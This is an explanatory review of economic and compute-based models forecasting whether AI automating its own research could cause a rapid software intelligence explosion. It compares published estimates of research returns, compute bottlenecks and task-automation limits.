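Davidson describes his treatment of investment as "hacky assumptions", because spending in the model follows growth rates that he set by hand. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI addressed this in *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (2025). GATE links a compute-based model of AI development to a model of economic growth, much as the original integrated assessment models linked climate science to economics. Investment in GATE depends on expected returns. When these are large, people consume less now and buy more chips and research, but they spread the investment over time because expanding faster costs more.

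This removes the need for a wake-up date, but it introduces other assumptions, about how much people value future consumption and how well they foresee what AI will do. Users of GATE still have to supply the effective compute needed for full automation and the way tasks are spread out below it, so better economics does not remove the two inputs that mattered most in Davidson's ranking. (The AI Futures Model also uses effective compute, but relates it to METR's time horizon.)

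Measured growth in effective compute has been much faster than Cotra or Davidson assumed. According to the Epoch AI figures that Alexander quotes, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year, through higher spending, cheaper computing and longer runs. Algorithmic efficiency has been rising threefold a year, and Epoch AI gives the same figure in its review of 2025. Together, these make effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take 3.9 years even if AI never sped up research any further, which is less than the five years Davidson estimated with that feedback included. If software improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, closing the gap would take about 2.6 years.

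These measurements also changed the forecast date. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model, which moved its estimate for full automation from 2040 to around 2030. Faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. Much of the remaining shift came from Crox's judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which lowered the estimated compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

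The supply of AI chips has kept growing in 2026. Venkat Somala and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in November that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom ships had doubled in one quarter, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The estimate covers only one supplier and one quarter, and developers also use chips to run experiments and serve customers, so it isn't a measure of how fast training runs are growing.

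Training compute may also be a less complete measure than it was in 2023. Epoch AI found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Over the same few months, developers began to use much more compute for answering questions and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. Davidson had partly allowed for this. He thought letting a model think for longer could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller, and including this in his model brought the estimated date forward by about five years.

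## How large are the returns to AI research effort?

In Davidson's 2023 model, the returns to software research, r, was 1.25. A feedback loop on fixed hardware speeds up when r is above 1, and later estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose AI supplies all the labour L in the research equation, so that L = kA for some constant k. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Doubling A multiplies this rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter only if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1.

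If λ − β = 0.39 and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the next three take 9.2, 7.0 and 5.3 months. The total time, including the first doubling, never exceeds about 4.2 years, however many doublings follow. With λ − β = −0.39 and the same first doubling, each doubling takes 31 per cent longer than the one before, and the next three take 15.7, 20.6 and 27 months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 3.9 years in the first case and 45 years in the second.

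Analysts can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because human research follows the same equation. The growth rate of efficiency, δL^λ/A^β, stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So if both have grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. If efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r is 1.5. How quickly progress accelerates depends on λ − β, which equals λ(1 − 1/r), so a low λ means slow acceleration even when r is well above 1.

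Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with AI researchers that write papers. At first the hardware runs one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, all the doublings fit within 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

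Progress could still be dramatic even if it gradually slows. If r is 0.7 and efficiency first doubles in one month, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the step L = kA depends on what A measures. If A measures how efficiently models run once trained, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = kA holds exactly. If A measures how efficiently developers train models, doubling it yields better researchers instead of more of them, so using the equation requires deciding how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number still rises in proportion to A, which they call "potentially questionable". The equation fits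 running efficiency better, but most estimates of r use training efficiency, which people have measured for longer.

### Harder ideas do not settle the question

Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find, but this doesn't rule out an r above 1. In one of their examples, keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is only about four doublings of research effort, while density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, so r is about 5, close to the value Davidson found for hardware. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about a third. Research got harder in both cases, so r has to be measured separately for AI software.

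Chan and colleagues caution that r should be lower in a software loop, where only labour grows, than in such estimates. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so their estimate reflects all inputs growing together.

### Estimates for particular fields

Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI produced estimates for several kinds of software. Eth and Davidson report five of these estimates, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives an interval for chess from the published standard error. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort.

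| Field | Estimate of 2024 | Estimate of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | between 1.2 and 1.9 (0.38 to 2.71) |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | |
| Language models | | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |

(Brackets hold 90 per cent intervals, except for chess, where the interval is 95 per cent. The 2024 figure for reinforcement learning concerns how much training data a program needs, not how much computing.)

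Seven of the eight central values are above 1. The exception is chess, the field with the best data on output. Only the interval for language models excludes values below 1. For the other fields in their study, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress. They assumed that software had improved at a constant rate and used Bayesian inference, with priors under which exponential growth was the typical outcome.

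A single average rate constrains the ratio of λ to β, but constrains either exponent very little. Averaged over the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's central values are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other so much that duplicated work hardly mattered. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent. Their hope is reasonable because the ratio comes from two observable growth rates. Estimating the exponents separately would require data on how progress responded when research effort grew unusually fast or slowly.

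### What counts as research effort?

Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which let information skip over layers of a network. Ho and Whitfill note that this idea owed much to computer vision. But counting all vision papers would include a lot of work that never helped language models. Paper counts also largely miss the people at AI companies who train models and publish nothing.

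Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate, from OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Staff doubled about 1.2 times a year and spending on computing about 1.9 times. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of the research budget, so the combined input doubled about 1.7 times a year. Training efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, which makes r about 0.96. This is half their estimate from papers on language models, and it falls below the threshold that the earlier estimate exceeded.

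The choice of input can matter even more than this. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, uses a figure for efficiency growth of 1.33 doublings a year. He collects several measures of research effort that could go in the denominator:

| Measure of research effort | Doublings a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 0.30 | 4.4 |
| Staff of leading AI companies | 1.24 | 1.07 |
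| Staff and computing of a leading company, combined | 1.66 | 0.80 |

None of these is clearly right. The first row includes many people whose work never reaches the best models, and the second leaves out everyone outside a few companies. Ho and Whitfill expect that adding academic research, which has grown more slowly than the companies, would raise r. But they note that outside ideas may contribute little if they don't work at the scale of the largest training runs. The third row measures what staff and computing achieve when both grow, but computing doesn't grow in a software loop. Tadepalli uses the second row for his main estimate, which suits the question better. However, part of what he credits to the staff may be due to their growing supply of chips.

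### How fast is software improving?

Efficiency, the numerator of r, is no easier to measure. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A similar study of image classifiers found a halving time of 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

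Hans Gundlach and colleagues produced two very different figures for software efficiency gains in 2025. In one study, they tracked the price of running openly available models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that software made this about 3.2 times cheaper each year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.75. In the other, they retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the computing savings to large training runs. They could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that save much more computing in large runs than in small ones contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of about 2.6 over the eleven years, or 9 per cent a year.

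Dividing each rate by the growth in staff at AI companies gives very different returns:

| What the study measured | Doublings a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running models, with hardware gains removed | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 1.43 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image classifiers | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.13 | 0.10 |

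The last figure is so low because it leaves out gains that depended on computers also growing. The transformer saves little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one, so developers benefited more from it as their runs grew. A study that compares old and new models counts this added benefit as software progress. If hardware stopped growing, this source of improvement would stop too, and the higher estimates of r would be too optimistic. But 9 per cent a year is probably too pessimistic for a company that already owns enormous computers. Its AI researchers would look for algorithms that work well at that scale, and the gains from any they found would count in full.

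Other figures are much higher than any in the table. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. Those declines partly reflect cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and the training of small models to imitate large ones. Studies of training also leave out most of what developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, so their estimates are too low. These disagreements are mostly about what to count as software progress, so more data of the same kind would not resolve them.

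Tadepalli gave half the weight to the price study and a sixth to each of the others, which gave him 1.33 doublings a year and r = 1.07. His 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and r is above 1 in 56 per cent of his simulations. An explosion in his model also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough, and both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges of the inputs to cover the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. He also chose the weights, and using the price study alone would raise r to 1.36.

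### From measurement to forecast by adjustment

Historical estimates of r are for human researchers with a growing supply of chips, but a forecast requires r for AI researchers on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson made a rough conversion. They thought gains in capability and improvements made after training might each double the measured value, which gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because hardware would stop growing.

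Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden set out the steps in more detail in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

| Step | Basis | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start with computer vision | Epoch AI's estimate | 1.4 |
| Add gains in capability | small AI experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, studies of human productivity 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after training | judgement | 4 |
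| Stop the growth of computing for experiments | judgement | 3 |
| Fix the scale of hardware | image recognition improved more slowly when measured at one fixed level | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy gains already made by the time AI takes over | assumed steady decline towards the limits of software | 1.2 |

The starting value and the end result are close only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The second step alone can determine whether r falls above or below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2 for this step. Using the 1.7 from the AI experiments instead gives a final value of about 1.0, and using the 2.5 from human productivity gives 1.5.

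They then gave r a range from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. About 58 per cent of the probability lies above 1, so they said software progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate. That percentage comes from their judgement about the range rather than from fitting the model to data.

At their median values, the loop barely accelerates. They assume that half of software progress comes from labour and half from computing used in experiments, which reduces the λ that applies to labour from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.25, λ − β is only 0.05, so each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the last. The value of r also falls steadily as software approaches its limits, and drops below 1 a sixth of the way there.

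The main source of fast progress in their model is the jump at the start, when AI takes over. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and estimate that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They then simulate what follows on fixed computing:

| Progress at recent rates | Squeezed into one year | Squeezed into four months |
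|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A simple calculation that doesn't use r gives almost the same probabilities for one year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software must advance six times as fast as before to produce three years of total progress in one, and twenty times as fast to produce ten. If the initial speed-up stayed constant for a year, 60 per cent of their range for it would be enough for three years of progress, and 17 per cent would be enough for ten. The probabilities are similar because simulations in which progress accelerates roughly balance those in which it slows down.

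Higher returns raise the chance of an extreme outcome. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the median r is 1.7 and software starts further from its limits. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, while the chance of at least three years' progress hardly changes, at 59 per cent.

### Guesses by a few people

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. In one survey, five researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would become. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5. When asked to estimate each source of improvement separately, they gave an average of 14. Davidson and Houlden doubled both averages to convert them to software progress, giving 10 and 28. They derived another estimate, 21, from interviews in which AI researchers guessed how much less they would achieve with a tenth of the computing power, and calculated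 15 from their own equation. They chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

Critics objected that such inputs are guesses by a few people, and that a long paper with equations and simulations makes them look better founded than they are. Davidson replied that the model has only four lines of code, and that most of the paper's length comes from examining each input from several angles. Stating the assumptions precisely lets others see what they imply and try different ones. He accepted that the estimate of how far software can improve was especially weak and more uncertain than the simulation allowed.

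This is a good reason to publish the assumptions, as is the AI Futures Project's defence of its own model. But it doesn't answer the worry about false confidence, because simulating thousands of combinations of guesses adds no information about whether the guesses are right. The paper warns that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", and its percentages are best read as a consistent statement of what two well-informed people believed in 2025.

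### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a simpler calculation in September 2026. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central values, which gives λ − β = 0.39, and calculated how long after full automation AI progress would become ten times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by about 1.31, so a tenfold increase takes about 8.5 doublings. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

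The calculation depends on the difference between λ and β, and Ho and Whitfill trusted only their ratio. Keeping the ratio and the first doubling time but lowering λ to more plausible values slows the acceleration considerably:

| Values used | r | λ | λ − β | Doublings needed | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three AI fields | 1.39 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 8.5 | 17 months |
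| Same r, researchers never duplicate work | 1.39 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 12 | 23 months |
| Same r, researchers often duplicate work | 1.39 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 20 | 37 months |
| Values behind the median r of 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 66 | about 10 years |

(The last row keeps r constant. In Davidson and Houlden's model it would fall below 1 long before the 66th doubling.)

The uncertainty in r has a similar effect. With λ still at 1.4 but r at 1.07, the bottom of the interval for language models, the tenfold increase takes about five and a half years, and with r below 1 it never happens.

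The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has enough computing to run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing than current systems. Replacing a few thousand people with that many AI researchers would presumably speed up research at once, before the loop had completed one doubling. If the initial speed-up were eightfold, as in Davidson and Houlden's median, progress would need to accelerate only slightly more to reach ten times today's pace.

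Chan and colleagues state two conditions. The first is that r stays at its estimated level while efficiency improves about 360-fold on the same hardware. The second is that no other bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of computing for experiments. They also warn that the research equation, which economists have tested on economies growing by a few per cent a year, may fail when research labour becomes extremely large. The equation implies that enough researchers could finish any amount of work in an afternoon, but some problems have to be solved in sequence, and a training run can take three months.

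## Can scarce compute or unautomated tasks stop the feedback loop?

Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold acceleration within a year and a half assumes that only the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows the feedback loop. But AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would have to share a limited number of chips, and they might be unable to do some parts of the research. Estimates of these limits since 2025 have depended heavily on what the analyst treats as scarce.

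### Three uses of computing

In their research, AI companies use compute to train new models, test ideas in experiments, and run the AI systems that do research. A shortage of compute for any of these could limit a software intelligence explosion.

AI researchers can't use a successor model until its training run has finished. If better algorithms make training eight times as efficient, a developer whose runs take 90 days must choose between training the same model in about 11 days and training a much better one in 90. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead keep improving one model after its main training run, though nobody knows how much improvement this would bring. New models also need data, and the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even today's pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can partly make up for this by learning from their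 own attempts.

At first, there seems to be plenty of computing power to run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives their minimum of two million and a maximum of 200 million. Running this workforce would take all the computing power OpenAI uses to run models, including what now serves customers. If the hardware then stayed fixed, the workforce could grow only as fast as software became more efficient.

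Experiments use the most computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. They found no data on how much computing companies use to run AI researchers.

### What companies' spending implies

If clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments, a fixed supply of chips need not stop the loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this through σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the computing used for experiments. In their model, AI can already replace human researchers. In terms of λ and β, their conditions for explosive growth are:

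| Value of σ | Condition on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β, so r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | labour's share of research spending times λ is larger than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

If σ is 1 and labour receives a third of research spending, r has to exceed 3. When Ho and Whitfill adjusted their own estimate this way, the effective returns fell by about two-thirds, to below 1. Among the central estimates for particular fields, only the one for solvers of logical formulas, 3.5, exceeds 3. If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough while ideas get harder to find, because the fixed supply of computing caps research effort. Ideas would get easier to find if β were negative, but Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

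They inferred σ from how companies responded to prices. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more computing per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. If that relative price doubles and the company uses twice as much computing per employee, σ is 1. If it changes nothing, σ is 0, and if it uses four times as much, σ is 2. In symbols,

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

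where K is research computing, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of computing.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for parts of the period from 2014 to 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, though the periods they list add up to 25. They took staff numbers from a business database and computing prices from chip rental rates. They took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites.

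Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and computing per employee rose by an even larger proportion. This implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour appears to replace computing easily.

They then replaced computing with the number of "frontier experiments", which are experiments as large as the company's main training runs. This number is research computing divided by training computing, multiplied by a factor x for how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

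The answers differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment of that size costs a hundred times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, which suggests that they were using it in place of people if we go by the falling price of computing, but that they could not do without frontier experiments if we go by the rising price of those experiments.

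Whitfill and Wu argue that if raw computing were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ. It changed the result completely, which is a reason to distrust the higher estimate. The lower estimate has a serious data problem. They had no record of research computing over time, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company and year, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The 90 per cent figure for OpenAI would make the ratio nine to one, 27 times as high, presumably because the two sources count experiments differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time could.

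They also tried other samples and price measures:

| Data | σ with computing | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| A different measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so σ could well be 1, in which case r would have to be far higher than most estimates. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

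### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1. But if an experiment is useful only when it is as large as the newest training run, better software does not increase the number of useful experiments, because each one has to match a more advanced model, so the ceiling remains if the number of chips is fixed.

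Developers could loosen the compute limit by learning from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of the main run is just as informative, Whitfill and Wu's factor x is 1,000. A constant x, however large, only raises the ceiling. For growth to keep accelerating when σ is below 1, x would have to keep rising, which means AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. If x rose half as fast as efficiency in percentage terms, for instance, r would have to exceed 2.

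Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small training runs. This works less well for ideas whose value depends on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer reduces the compute needed for large training runs by a factor of 10 to 50, while some improvements of this kind helped little or even did harm at small scale, so a developer that relied only on small tests might discard its best ideas.

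In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that if algorithmic progress depended on experiments near the size of the largest training runs, it should already have slowed. Over the previous decade, the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments near that size fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the extreme view that progress depends only on the number of such experiments, and it suggests that Whitfill and Wu's constant ratio is wrong. It doesn't show that progress could continue on fixed hardware, because researchers' computing power grew throughout the decade.

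Even a σ below 1 allows a large speed-up if it is close enough to 1. Davidson calculated how much faster research could go with unlimited AI labour and today's computing:

| σ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | about 100 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 |

Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing as a reason to expect a software explosion to fizzle. Davidson replies that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour many thousandfold. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company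 were as good as its best researcher.

He also finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He therefore thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. This range depends on his judgement about the maximum speed and on his assumption that compute has half the weight in research. If the weight is two thirds, which is closer to compute's share of OpenAI's research budget, the maximum speed at σ = 0.83 drops from 32 to about 8. That is below the level he finds plausible, so someone who shares his intuition about maximum speed would have to choose a higher σ.

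Davidson gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Cunningham, writing for METR (2026), list shortages of data and of each kind of computing among the reasons an acceleration might not last, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Capability and efficiency

The loop could also stall on research tasks that AI can't do, even with plenty of computing for experiments. The basic research equation leaves this out, because it assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, all of them essential, and tracks AI's capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is AI's output per unit of computing on the tasks it can do, and it determines how large a workforce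 the fixed stock of chips can support. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, that also counts as a gain in efficiency.

The table uses his formula with his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It shows total research as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone.

| Tasks AI can do | AI workforce 10 times the human one | AI workforce 1,000 times the human one | Unlimited AI workforce |
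|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | about 210 | about 370 |
| 99% | 11 | about 960 | about 130,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a larger AI workforce soon stops helping, because people still have to do the other half. If the AI workforce is only ten times the human one, raising capability from 90 to 99 per cent of tasks adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to rise fast enough, and whichever has the lower returns eventually determines how fast growth is.

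The returns to efficiency correspond to r. The returns to capability are the number of times the ceiling in the table's last column doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Both have to exceed 1.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli inferred capability from METR's time horizon. He assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, and used the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He attributed 46 per cent of the growth in the horizon to software and counted only that share, because the rest would not occur in a feedback loop on fixed hardware.

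| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulated draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In the central estimates, doubling cumulative research effort raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about 11-fold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient. Returns to research were lower for efficiency than for the ceiling in 80 per cent of the draws. The growth rate of efficiency was the largest source of uncertainty and often determined whether an explosion occurred. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced one, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

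The high estimate for capability is uncertain. It relies on the lengths of just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would lower the returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Assuming that AI cannot make up at all for a shortage of human work (σ = 0) would lower them by a similar amount, and making both changes would lower them to about 0.5. Tadepalli notes that no direct estimate of this σ exists, and he took his central value from Epoch AI's GATE model.

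### Why 49 per cent is not a forecast

The 49 per cent figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs. It also combines growth rates from different periods. Staff numbers mostly date from late 2022 onwards, while the main efficiency study covers April 2024 to November 2025.

The model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers. A draw can therefore count as an explosion even if, in reality, the researchers would run out of chips for experiments or have to wait for training runs. Including those limits would lower the percentage of draws that count as explosions. Other omissions could make that percentage too low. People always keep some tasks in the model, so AI never fully automates research. AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, though its better judgement might improve every experiment.

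The model also has no time limit, so a draw counts as an explosion if growth eventually keeps accelerating, however slowly. With returns of 1.07, each further doubling of cumulative research effort eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent. Many of these explosions might therefore not compress years of progress into months, and the simulation does not estimate how many would.

### Picking the low apples first

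Research can also stall if AI runs out of improvements that it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while people are slower and can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left is

h e^(−pH − qM) + (1 − h) e^(−pH)

where h is the share within the agent's reach, H and M are the amounts spent on human and machine effort, and p and q are the rates at which each finds apples.

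Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples, and people have already picked half of those at every height. The apples left within the agent's reach are 20 per cent of the original total. Once it has picked them, 30 per cent remain, and the agent can't pick any more however long it works. If people then do as much work as they did before, they halve what remains, to 15 per cent. The agent gives progress a one-time boost, but people go on removing the same proportion of the remaining apples as before. In most other models, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress.

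Cunningham and Shetty thought that, as of March 2026, agents could advance well-studied optimisation problems by about as much as a professional could in a week (or a month, elsewhere in the same piece). Two copies of an agent do not match two humans, however, because both copies look for the same improvements. A more capable model can find harder improvements, so they expect each new generation to bring a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns.

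Some of the evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model, GPT-2, as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, entrants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. A training method devised by people cut the time by 21 per cent, while two improvements made with AI cut it by about 1 per cent each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because people found the training method early, when more large savings remained. In a separate test, an AI agent tried about 700 changes to a training program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they made training about 11 per cent faster. Andrej Karpathy, the researcher who ran the test, said that the gains were real and that he had missed them himself, but that they were not yet groundbreaking research.

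This evidence is already dated, because agents can now do more. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The increase is consistent with the model, which allows successive agents to have higher limits, but it means a limit observed in one generation may not last long.

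For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of the agents' time horizon must lead to improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon. This requires many possible improvements that are just beyond what current agents can make. If there are few, progress slows until people have made enough of the harder improvements to build more capable agents.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt" that ends when the parts of the software that AI has not improved limit overall efficiency. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one important component of training by 23 per cent, but Whitfill and Wu put the saving in total training time at 1 per cent.

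Tadepalli's estimate of capability assumes that a given time horizon always corresponds to the same share of research tasks. The apple-picking model also calls this into question, because an agent's horizon in Cunningham and Shetty's model depends on what other agents have already done. It is long on an algorithm that only people have worked on, and much shorter once agents have taken the easy gains. Horizons measured on fresh test problems could therefore overstate how much agents can add to software that earlier agents have already optimised. However, Cunningham and Shetty assume that agents are plentiful, so their model leaves out efficiency, which Tadepalli found to be the more likely constraint.

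## What did the models assume without saying so?

Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs for his simulation but put them all into the same equations, so his results reflect uncertainty about the inputs but not about the equations. A confidence interval around r has the same limitation. Ord examined several choices built into such equations. Modellers had disclosed some of these choices, and a wrong choice does not always make an explosion look more likely.

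### The power law

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the research equation reduces to

dA/dt = k A^p

where p is 1+λ−β. Growth is superexponential only if p is above 1, and any such p leads to a singularity. A modeller who uses this equation and finds superexponential growth has therefore found a singularity as well, simply by choosing a power of A.

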